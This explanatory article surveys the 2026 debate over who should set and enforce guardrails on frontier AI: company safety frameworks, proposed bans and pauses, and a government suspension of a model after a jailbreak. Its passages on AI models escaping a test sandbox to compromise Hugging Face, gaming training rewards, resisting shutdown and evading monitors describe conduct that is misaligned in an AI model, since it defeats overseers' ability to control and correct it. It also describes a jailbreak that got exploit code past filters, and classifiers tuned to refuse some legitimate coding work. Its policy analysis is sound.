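# Who should build the guardrails before powerful AI systems are released: companies, governments and the pressure of the AI race

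## Guardrails, release and who can stop a model today

In the debate over artificial intelligence, a guardrail is any safeguard that limits what an AI system can do or who can use it. Some guardrails are technical, such as training a model to decline certain requests, filtering its answers and monitoring for misuse. Others are institutional, such as tests by outsiders, audits and laws. The dispute over who should build them mainly concerns frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability of their time. Laws usually identify these models by the computing power used to train them or by the developer's revenue. People disagree about whether a company should have to show that a system is safe before building it, before selling it or only after something has gone wrong. They also disagree about whether the company, a government or an outside body that a government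 has licensed should make the final decision.

AI guardrails and the release of new models became election issues in the United States in 2026. In April Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, previewed a model called Mythos. It found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's own makers) in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Several bills on frontier AI await the new Congress, which sits from January 2027.

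### The life of a model

To train a frontier model, a company commits chips, electricity, data and staff to a run whose results it can predict only roughly. The risk at this stage is that the model will gain an ability for which nobody has a safeguard ready. The appropriate guardrail is a condition the company must meet before training starts. Some developers write such conditions into a safety framework, a published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to safeguards the company promises to have in place. Some legislators want to put them in law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) surveys pending bills, including the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect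 the public from the risks.

Training has two broad phases. Developers first have the model predict text across a vast body of data, from which it can absorb knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. They then reward it for good answers or completed tasks, and it can learn to earn the reward in ways they did not intend. In this second phase, a model that practises with software tools and a network connection may also reach computers outside the exercise. Developers can filter the data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, isolate the practice environment and monitor training as it runs. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge by six technology companies, also covers training. Its terms, as described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), include controls that monitor models during training and prevent them from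 hacking.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, including for research on the next model. It can start well before any customer sees the model. The users at this stage are few and known to the company, but the model may have access to source code, servers and the company's safety tools, and it may misbehave before any outsider has examined it. Anyone who steals the model at this stage also gets it without the filters meant for customers. Guardrails for internal deployment resemble ordinary security practice and include narrow permissions, complete logs, human sign-off for risky actions and a second system that checks the model's actions.

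A rule that covers only release does not address any of this, so some bills go further. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model if the Secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring. Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the bill in November. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her version would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, which means using AI systems to build more capable successors with little or no human involvement.

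Before release, developers may invite outsiders to attack the model, a practice known as red-teaming. Anthropic did so before it launched two versions of a new model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards. Such safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get past the developer's protections, while capability evaluations measure what the model can do without them. A model with alarming capabilities may still be fit to sell if its safeguards are hard to get past. Testers can miss things in both kinds of test, especially when they have little time or see only the finished product, so they usually want earlier and deeper access.

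Release means making a model available outside the company that built it, through a product, an interface for programmers or published weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine the model's behaviour). A company can release a model in stages. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. The main guardrail in such a limited release is the choice of customer, and the main risk is a careless partner or a stolen account.

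General release lets anyone sign up, so the developer no longer knows its users and has to build the guardrails into the product. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several layers of guardrails in Fable 5, which runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests and added classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange for harmful cybersecurity work. When a classifier flags a request, Fable 5 does not answer it; since the end of June, the request has gone to a less capable model instead. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic set these to flag many requests it believed harmless. With this "safety margin", a user who gets slightly past the filter usually obtains only something benign, but legitimate users have some ordinary work refused. Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days so that its staff can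 study attacks and shut them down.

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. It distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a class of behaviours. As long as the model runs on computers the developer controls, the developer can respond to either kind by retraining a filter, closing accounts or switching the model off.

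A developer loses this control once it publishes a model's weights. Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own machines, train away its refusals and leave out the filters, and nobody can recall the copies. Any guardrails therefore have to come before release, through what the model learns or the decision whether to publish the weights.

A release gate is a point that a model may not pass until it meets a stated condition and someone with the power to refuse has agreed. Despite the name, a gate can come at any stage, including before training or internal deployment. A test is not a gate if nobody has to act on its result. An official's veto with no stated condition is not a gate either, though it can stop a model just as effectively.

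### Writing the standard, checking it and refusing

Controlling a model's release involves three jobs that are often lumped together as "oversight": writing the standard, checking whether the model meets it, and deciding whether to block its release. Different parties can do these jobs. A legislature can write a standard and leave the checking to private auditors, and a company can hire an outside auditor but keep the release decision for itself.

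All three jobs came into dispute within days of the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic set the launch standard itself. It reasoned that no tester had found a universal jailbreak and that the layers of defence together reduced Fable's risks to about those of models already on the market. Outsiders had helped with the checking, and more unplanned checking followed when researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, obtained code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that every other model it tried, including several of its own older ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had the most to lose from a different result, and no independent replication accompanied its comparison.

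Anthropic and the government have both used the power to refuse access to a model. Anthropic did so first, when it kept Mythos 5 from the general public. Then, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar all foreign nationals from the two models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration had also asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

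Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of the concern, so the government had not told the company what standard it was applying. Anthropic inferred that the problem was the jailbreak and trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, accepting that the filter would interrupt more innocent coding work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found them "extraordinarily strong". On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return to a group of US organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies by Bove's count, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable. No US statute laid down a procedure for approving an AI model, but Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable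 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, as writing that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

Anthropic said government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a transparent process set by statute. In the same statement, it argued that recalling a product over one narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry if that became the general rule. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks. The draft scale rates a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different offensive tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily someone could find the technique. If governments came to rely on such a scale, companies would be writing the standard that officials use to block their releases.

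### Who can stop a frontier model in December 2026

| Who | What is voluntary | What is binding | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Its safety framework, most outside testing and the White House Accord | Duties under state and EU law, and any federal order | Can halt at any stage until it publishes the weights |
| US federal government | Review for up to 30 days before release, if the developer opts in | Export controls | Cannot withhold a licence, because none exists; can bar foreign nationals from a model |
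| US states | No general scheme of review before release | Safety disclosures and incident reports in some states; audits in Illinois | No general power to approve a release; can enforce the duties they impose |
| The EU | A code of practice for general-purpose models | The AI Act's duties to assess and reduce serious risks | No approval before release; the European Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall in the EU, with fines behind it |

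The executive order of June 2026 that set up the voluntary review states that it authorises no mandatory licence or preclearance (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Yet ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to take a commercial model off the market. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. Export controls are an awkward way to stop a release. The directive amounted to a full stop only because Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, and a developer that could do so might have kept serving Americans. However, the directive also covered foreign employees, so it restricted some internal use, which a rule about release alone would have missed.

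It is hard to judge from outside how voluntary the review is in practice. The White House finalised its framework for testing models in August but had not published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. A company that has watched a competitor lose its newest product overnight has a strong reason to opt in. The Accord carries no comparable threat, although its signatories have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

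Five positions compete over how these powers should change:

- Developers should have to prove that they can control their systems before they build more capable ones, a view that underlies bills to pause development such as the one from Sanders and Casar.
- The companies that build the models understand them best and should write and run the safeguards themselves, under public pledges such as the Accord.
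- A government agency should test frontier models before release and have the legal power to block those that fail.
- Governments should license private evaluators to do the checking, as California will under a law that, IAPP reports, has a state agency designate "independent verification organizations".
- Nobody should need approval before releasing a model, because approval delays useful systems and gives officials a hold over companies they dislike, a danger that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute saw even in the voluntary order of June, as Tom's Hardware reported.

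## The case for proving control before building further

People who want safety established first argue that a developer should not build an AI system beyond a given level of capability, let alone release it, until the developer can show that people will be able to control it. Control roughly means that people can tell what the system is doing, keep it within limits they set, and correct it or shut it down when they choose. Under this view, the burden of proof is on the developer, who should not build the next system if nobody can tell whether it would be controllable.

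In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, drew wide attention to a version of this demand with an open letter. It called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly, according to the letter's terms as quoted in a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026). More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. No industry-wide pause followed, and even a full six-month pause could have ended without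 anyone learning how to control a stronger system.

In October 2025 the institute published a statement that replaced the time limit with a condition. Its signatories, including Bengio and his fellow deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. As quoted by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the statement says the prohibition should remain until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", along with "strong public buy-in". A developer that convincingly demonstrated control would therefore still need the public's consent. The statement does not specify who decides when a consensus exists or what evidence should produce one.

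### Why the developer should carry the burden

The argument has four steps:

1. A sufficiently capable system that people cannot control could do harm that nobody can undo.
2. Once such a system is running, people may be unable to withdraw it in time.
3. The developer holds most of the evidence about what the system can do and how it behaves.
4. The developer should therefore have to show that people can control the system before building or releasing it.

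Supporters reject the usual way of making technology safe, which is to let things fail and then fix them, because they believe some harm from AI would be irreversible. The usual method depends on people surviving a failure and still being able to fix things. It would not work if a system permanently took control away from people, or helped someone release an engineered disease that killed a large part of humanity. But few AI failures are of this kind. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also recounts incidents at Anthropic and Meta. These cases are good evidence that developers can lose control of a system, but weak evidence about permanent harm, because the companies involved recovered. Irreversibility justifies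 a special rule for systems above some threshold of danger, but it is no reason to delay other systems.

Estimates of the danger differ enormously, even within the industry. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, calls an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. The argument does not depend on Scholz being right. Suppose the chance of an irreversible catastrophe is *p* if a company builds now and *q* if it waits, the catastrophe would cost *L*, and waiting costs *C*. Waiting is then worthwhile if

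(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*.

If *L* is large enough, a fall in risk from 2% to 1% could justify a long delay. But under the formula, a high risk alone doesn't justify waiting. If nobody learns anything during the delay and the same people still build the system, *q* equals *p* and waiting has downsides but no benefit. Anyone arguing for delay therefore has to explain what people would do with the time.

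The loss from waiting, *C*, may be large. Amodei cites AI's great benefits as one reason against a pause. Representative Greg Casar, who wants a pause, also expects "medical breakthroughs" from AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), and notes that his bill would not pause all AI systems. Some patients could die before a delayed cure arrives, so supporters of delay cannot claim that waiting does no lasting harm. They can argue that humanity would recover from a late cure but might not recover from losing control, and that existing models would keep helping researchers during a pause. How much that help reduces the loss depends on how much of the hoped-for medicine needs systems stronger than today's.

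How hard a model is to withdraw depends on how it reaches its users. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, but no developer can recall published or stolen weights, and switching off a system might fail if it can copy itself elsewhere. Someone must also notice that a model needs to be withdrawn. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done in July, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

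The July incident also happened during testing, when a rule about public release would not have applied. That is the best reason to require proof of control before developers build a model or use it internally, as well as before they release it. The argument is weaker for a modest new model that its developer keeps isolated and watches closely, because the developer has a good chance of stopping it.

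It is easier to show that the developer holds the evidence. It has the weights, the training records and the logs of internal use, while outsiders can see only what it chooses or is legally required to share. It can therefore produce the evidence more easily than anyone else, but it may not understand it either. Sanders, Casar's co-sponsor, argues that company leaders admit they are losing control of the technology and that it is irresponsible to let them go further. If they do admit this, the developer also lacks the proof he wants from it. The developer also has a commercial interest in a favourable reading, so its duty to supply the evidence should not give it the right to judge that evidence.

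These premises make the conclusion reasonable for the most dangerous systems, though the developer's better access to evidence would not be enough if the harm were reversible. The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. If the public carries it, some unsafe systems will be released. Putting it on the developer means some safe systems will never be released, but it makes sense to prefer that mistake when the harm from an unsafe system could be permanent.

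Casar says that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". That is too strong, since American carmakers certify their own vehicles, though against federal standards, and most software reaches the public without approval. Medicines are a better precedent because manufacturers must show safety and benefit before selling them. But drug regulators mainly control human testing and sales, and a chemist may usually make a new compound in the laboratory without showing that it is safe. Supporters who want proof before a model exists are asking for something closer to the rules on dangerous pathogens or nuclear material.

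### What would count as proof

Nobody can prove that a complex system will behave well in every situation. However many tests it passes, it could still escape its controls in circumstances the testers did not try, and one escape is enough to show that the controls have failed. More capable systems are harder to test, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. A sensible standard would therefore require strong evidence rather than certainty. A developer might have to show, for example, that shutdown works when the model has a reason to resist it and that monitors catch a model that is deliberately trying to evade them. The developer could present this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

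Some researchers doubt that anyone can meet even this standard. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, argue that scientists and regulators cannot reliably determine a model's future dangers. As Common Dreams reports, they expect case-by-case approval to let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". They are criticizing Amodei's plans for testing models, but their argument is also a problem for the demand for proof. If nobody can establish how dangerous a model is, no developer can provide that proof, and a pause that ends only with proof of control becomes a ban in practice.

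Supporters can accept this and say that building something nobody knows how to assess would be reckless. That position is consistent, but they should then defend it as a ban and count the losses from delay over decades instead of months. A condition that nobody can state precisely is also dangerous, because the official who applies it can refuse any company for any reason. *Bern notice*, a Blaze Media opinion column that takes the dangers of AI seriously, warns that the Sanders and Casar plan could lead to politicised decisions of this kind.

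Asking for proof one step at a time would be more workable. Before training a somewhat stronger model, a developer would have to show control over its current model and give evidence that the same methods will work on the stronger one. The developer would not need a general theory of how to control superintelligence. This approach depends on small steps, and it would fail if capabilities jumped between one model and the next.

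### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Its three main parts are a permanent ban on superintelligence, restrictions on dangerous capabilities that might lead to it, and a temporary pause on advanced AI.

The ban covers both developing and deploying superintelligence, which is defined in two ways. The sponsors' press release, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or one capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Three weeks earlier, the summary Sanders and Casar issued with their announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains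 or tasks, including systems that someone could easily modify to do so.

The later version is stricter, since a system has to surpass people in most domains, but it is still hard to apply. A model might outperform the average adult in most domains long before it outperforms the leading expert in each, and a court would need to know which comparison Congress meant. The part about destroying or disempowering humanity is hard to apply for a different reason. Nobody can safely test for that ability directly, so regulators would have to infer it from lesser abilities.

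That is presumably why the bill also covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, instead reads the definition of superintelligence itself as including several abilities of this sort, such as speeding up AI research or continuing to run after a human tries to shut the system down. The sponsors' own summaries do not define it that way. The difference matters because a broader definition would bring many more systems under a permanent ban.

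Some existing models may already have precursor characteristics. The bill's sponsors say that AI can create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* correctly says that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, but it could still prohibit some or require changes to others. The new regulator would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might be able to keep a model by changing it.

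The pause covers systems trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Officials can check this number before training begins, and more easily than they can check for deception. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because a later model may reach the same ability with less of it and a large model may be harmless.

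The bill's pause would start at once and end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Neither condition requires anyone to have learned how to control a more powerful system. A president who wanted the pause over could staff the department quickly and have it write weak rules, and one who wanted it to last could leave posts empty. Proof of control would come later, to a standard set by the department and its scientific advisers. A company that builds or sells advanced AI would then need a charter, as Stan reports, and would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

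According to Tom's Guide, the department could also order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare these prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could be forced to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, MeriTalk explains, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also direct the United States to seek agreements with other countries against superintelligence and to use export controls for the same purpose.

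Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems. Not everyone worried about superintelligence did. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". The bill stayed in committee, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. The Democratic majorities there should help, but President Trump has said of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

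### Khanna, El-Sayed and self-improving systems

Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor of the Sanders and Casar bill, has a narrower plan. According to news reports summarised by Crowell & Moring in November, his Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal guardrails are in place. It would also create criminal penalties for AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards. A separate offence, under the heading "crimes against humanity", would cover deploying models that destroy civilian populations.

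Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, built his framework on the Sanders and Casar proposal. He calls for a ban on both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, an independent AI safety agency and mandatory reporting of breaches. Unlike El-Sayed's ban, Khanna's restriction would have an end point. Both are still outlines, and much would depend on how a statute defined "capable of" self-improvement. Engineers already use models to help write the software that trains their successors, so a loose definition could cover existing models.

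Both men have good reason to single out recursive self-improvement. The step-by-step approach to proof works only if people have time to study one model before the next arrives. Self-improvement shortens that time, and evidence about the older model may be of little use in judging the newer one. Casar also told reporters that his bill targets this process. A limit on self-improvement would leave developers free to improve models by slower means, so it would sacrifice fewer benefits than a general pause. But it would be harder to enforce, because it governs how a company uses a model on its own premises.

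### Ban, pause and slower pace

Proposals to restrain AI development have very different consequences, although public debate often treats them all as a "pause". An indefinite ban, such as the Sanders and Casar bill on superintelligence, forbids a kind of system with no stated way for the ban to end. A conditional pause stops work until a specified condition is met. The prohibition in the October 2025 statement is a conditional pause, because a scientific consensus and public support would end it. A slowdown lets companies keep building but requires them to take longer over each advance.

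Amodei favours a slower pace, but in an essay of 30 November 2026 he called a pause or stop "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons, as quoted by Common Dreams, were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. His legislative proposals include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors. He also said Anthropic had delayed the first phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend).

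A fixed delay gives people time to find problems, but it ends whether or not they have solved them. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, called the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and said that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Amodei would also require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further. A company that could not meet a threshold would have to stop until it could, which is a conditional pause for that company. How much Amodei differs from the people who demand proof therefore depends largely on how demanding the thresholds are and who decides whether a company has met them.

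Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, notes that Amodei's fear of authoritarian states getting ahead applies to a pause by the United States or Anthropic alone. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. Amodei came close to answering in February 2026, when he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same, and in January Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had also paused, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Both men set a condition for slowing or pausing development, whereas the October 2025 statement sets one for resuming it. Companies and countries that refuse to join are a serious obstacle to any pause, but their refusal does not show that the systems are safe to build.

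Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely, and he adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He and the supporters of a pause agree that nobody should build a system that people cannot control, but they disagree about the burden of proof. Amodei would keep building until the evidence showed that companies could not do so safely, whereas the supporters of a pause would wait for evidence that they could. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or of how it would discover that it could not. Without one, Amodei's promise to stop gives outsiders little protection, because Anthropic would decide when the evidence had changed.

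## The case for leaving safeguards to the companies

Some people think AI companies should judge whether a model is safe enough to build or release. They argue that a company's engineers know its models better than any official could and can repair a faulty safeguard in days. They also say that a company loses money when its model does harm, and that a detailed law may be out of date within months. Anthropic and OpenAI already test their models under their own safety frameworks, and President Trump endorsed the general approach in September 2026 when he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

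### Knowledge, speed and the cost of failure

Many guardrails are changes to a model or to the computers it runs on, so only the developer can build them. After the July incident at Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI rebuilt its research systems and cut them off from the internet. It now has teams of its strongest models try to break out or contact agents they should not be able to reach, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). An outside inspector would need OpenAI's models, computers and permission to run such a test.

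However, companies can share what they know with outsiders. Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, a private version of its August 2026 Risk Report and extensive other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted Anthropic's main conclusion but questioned another. A developer's knowledge is a good reason for it to build the guardrails, but a weaker reason to prevent others from checking them.

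Companies can also act faster than legislatures. OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August, a day after it concluded that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By the time it published *Path to Astra* on 1 September, it had run more tests, decided that Astra did have those abilities and announced stronger safeguards for its release. Congress received the FRONTIER Act in June and still had not passed it in December. In remarks quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei contrasts AI's "lightning pace" with legislation that "moves very slowly", although he was arguing for stronger law.

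Anthropic's early rules show how quickly a detailed standard can go out of date. Its first policy, from 2023, called for a safety margin covering a sixfold increase in a model's scale. A year later, the company admitted that its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). When readers found an ambiguous definition in the February 2026 version, Anthropic corrected it in just over five weeks. A statute with the same flaw would have needed an amendment. But a company can weaken a rule as quickly as it can correct one, and a legislature could impose a general duty and let an expert body update the details. The fact that rules go out of date is therefore an objection to detailed statutes more than to law in general.

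The financial argument is that companies have their own reasons to be careful. Anthropic had to switch off its newest models in June. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put off selling shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Companies can also face lawsuits. Amodei wants them to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation.

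These incentives become weaker as the possible harm grows. Suppose a safeguard costs *c* and reduces the chance of a disaster by *d*, and the disaster would cost society *L*. The safeguard is worth buying for society if

*d* × *L* > *c*.

A company's shareholders cannot lose more than the company's value, *V*. If the disaster would cost more than that, the safeguard pays for them only if

*d* × *V* > *c*.

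If a company is worth $1 trillion and a disaster would cost $10 trillion, a safeguard that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10 billion to society but at most $1 billion to shareholders. A company that considers only its shareholders will not pay $3 billion for it. Real safeguards can be expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Amodei and Zvi Mowshowitz both conclude that liability alone cannot ensure safety. Liability gives companies good reason to prevent ordinary failures but too little to prevent catastrophes.

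### How a safety framework works

The two leading safety frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI was rewriting in August 2026. Both companies define capability thresholds, evaluate their models against them, apply safeguards and then decide whether to proceed.

A capability threshold describes an ability that would make a model much more dangerous. OpenAI tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder, it includes a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new and irreversible. It studies less well understood dangers separately. Each tracked area has two levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected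 systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Anthropic has four main thresholds:

| Threshold | What the model could do | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Keep filters, access controls, bug bounties and security at least as strong as they are now |
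| New chemical and biological weapons | Replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop such a weapon | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the likeliest routes to a weapon |
| Sabotage by a model | Use its access to important systems to make a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on the model's abilities and tendencies, and on how Anthropic monitors it |
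| Automated research | Replace large, leading research teams or dramatically speed up their work | Improve security, log all critical AI development work, test alignment and strengthen red-teaming |

The company then uses tests and expert judgement to assess whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic no longer specifies all the tests in advance, because it cannot yet say which ones will be conclusive. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on what its models can do, which safeguards it uses and how much risk remains. OpenAI prepares one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards.

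A model that crosses a threshold usually needs different safeguards but isn't prohibited. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before releasing a model at the High level, and also during development for a model at the Critical level. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires these safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which leaves OpenAI to judge how much risk is acceptable.

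Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that developers give a strong argument that their models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It does not promise to meet this standard on its own, because it fears the world could become less safe if one company paused while less careful rivals continued. Its own plans are mostly work it expects to complete whatever its competitors do.

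In the last step at Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can proceed. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its directors. The board and the trust have to approve a Risk Report only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on comparing the dangers of its models with those that other companies' models already pose.

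OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before it goes to customers. An internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the findings, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight. OpenAI says it has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. A company's own review process can therefore hold back a release, although the people who can refuse belong to the organisation that wants to release the model.

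### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research currently focuses on research into AI itself. A model would meet it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if the pace of AI progress doubled and automation was plausibly a substantial cause.

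Doubling the speed means fitting two years of progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, which together have the effect of a 3 × 3 = 9-fold increase in computing power. At double the speed, one year would have the effect of a 9 × 9 = 81-fold increase. Doubling researchers' productivity may not meet this test, because twice as much research does not necessarily produce twice as much progress. The new pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.

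No single test can measure all this. In February 2026, under an older version of the policy, Anthropic found it "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed an AI research threshold. METR later agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

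On 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go.

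Anthropic had already begun work on the safeguards for this threshold. One was an internal red team that could find more substantial jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. In February, Anthropic set a deadline of January 2027 for this goal. It built an automated system, compared it with bug bounties on its biological weapons filters and declared the goal complete in October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Finishing early is a good sign, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

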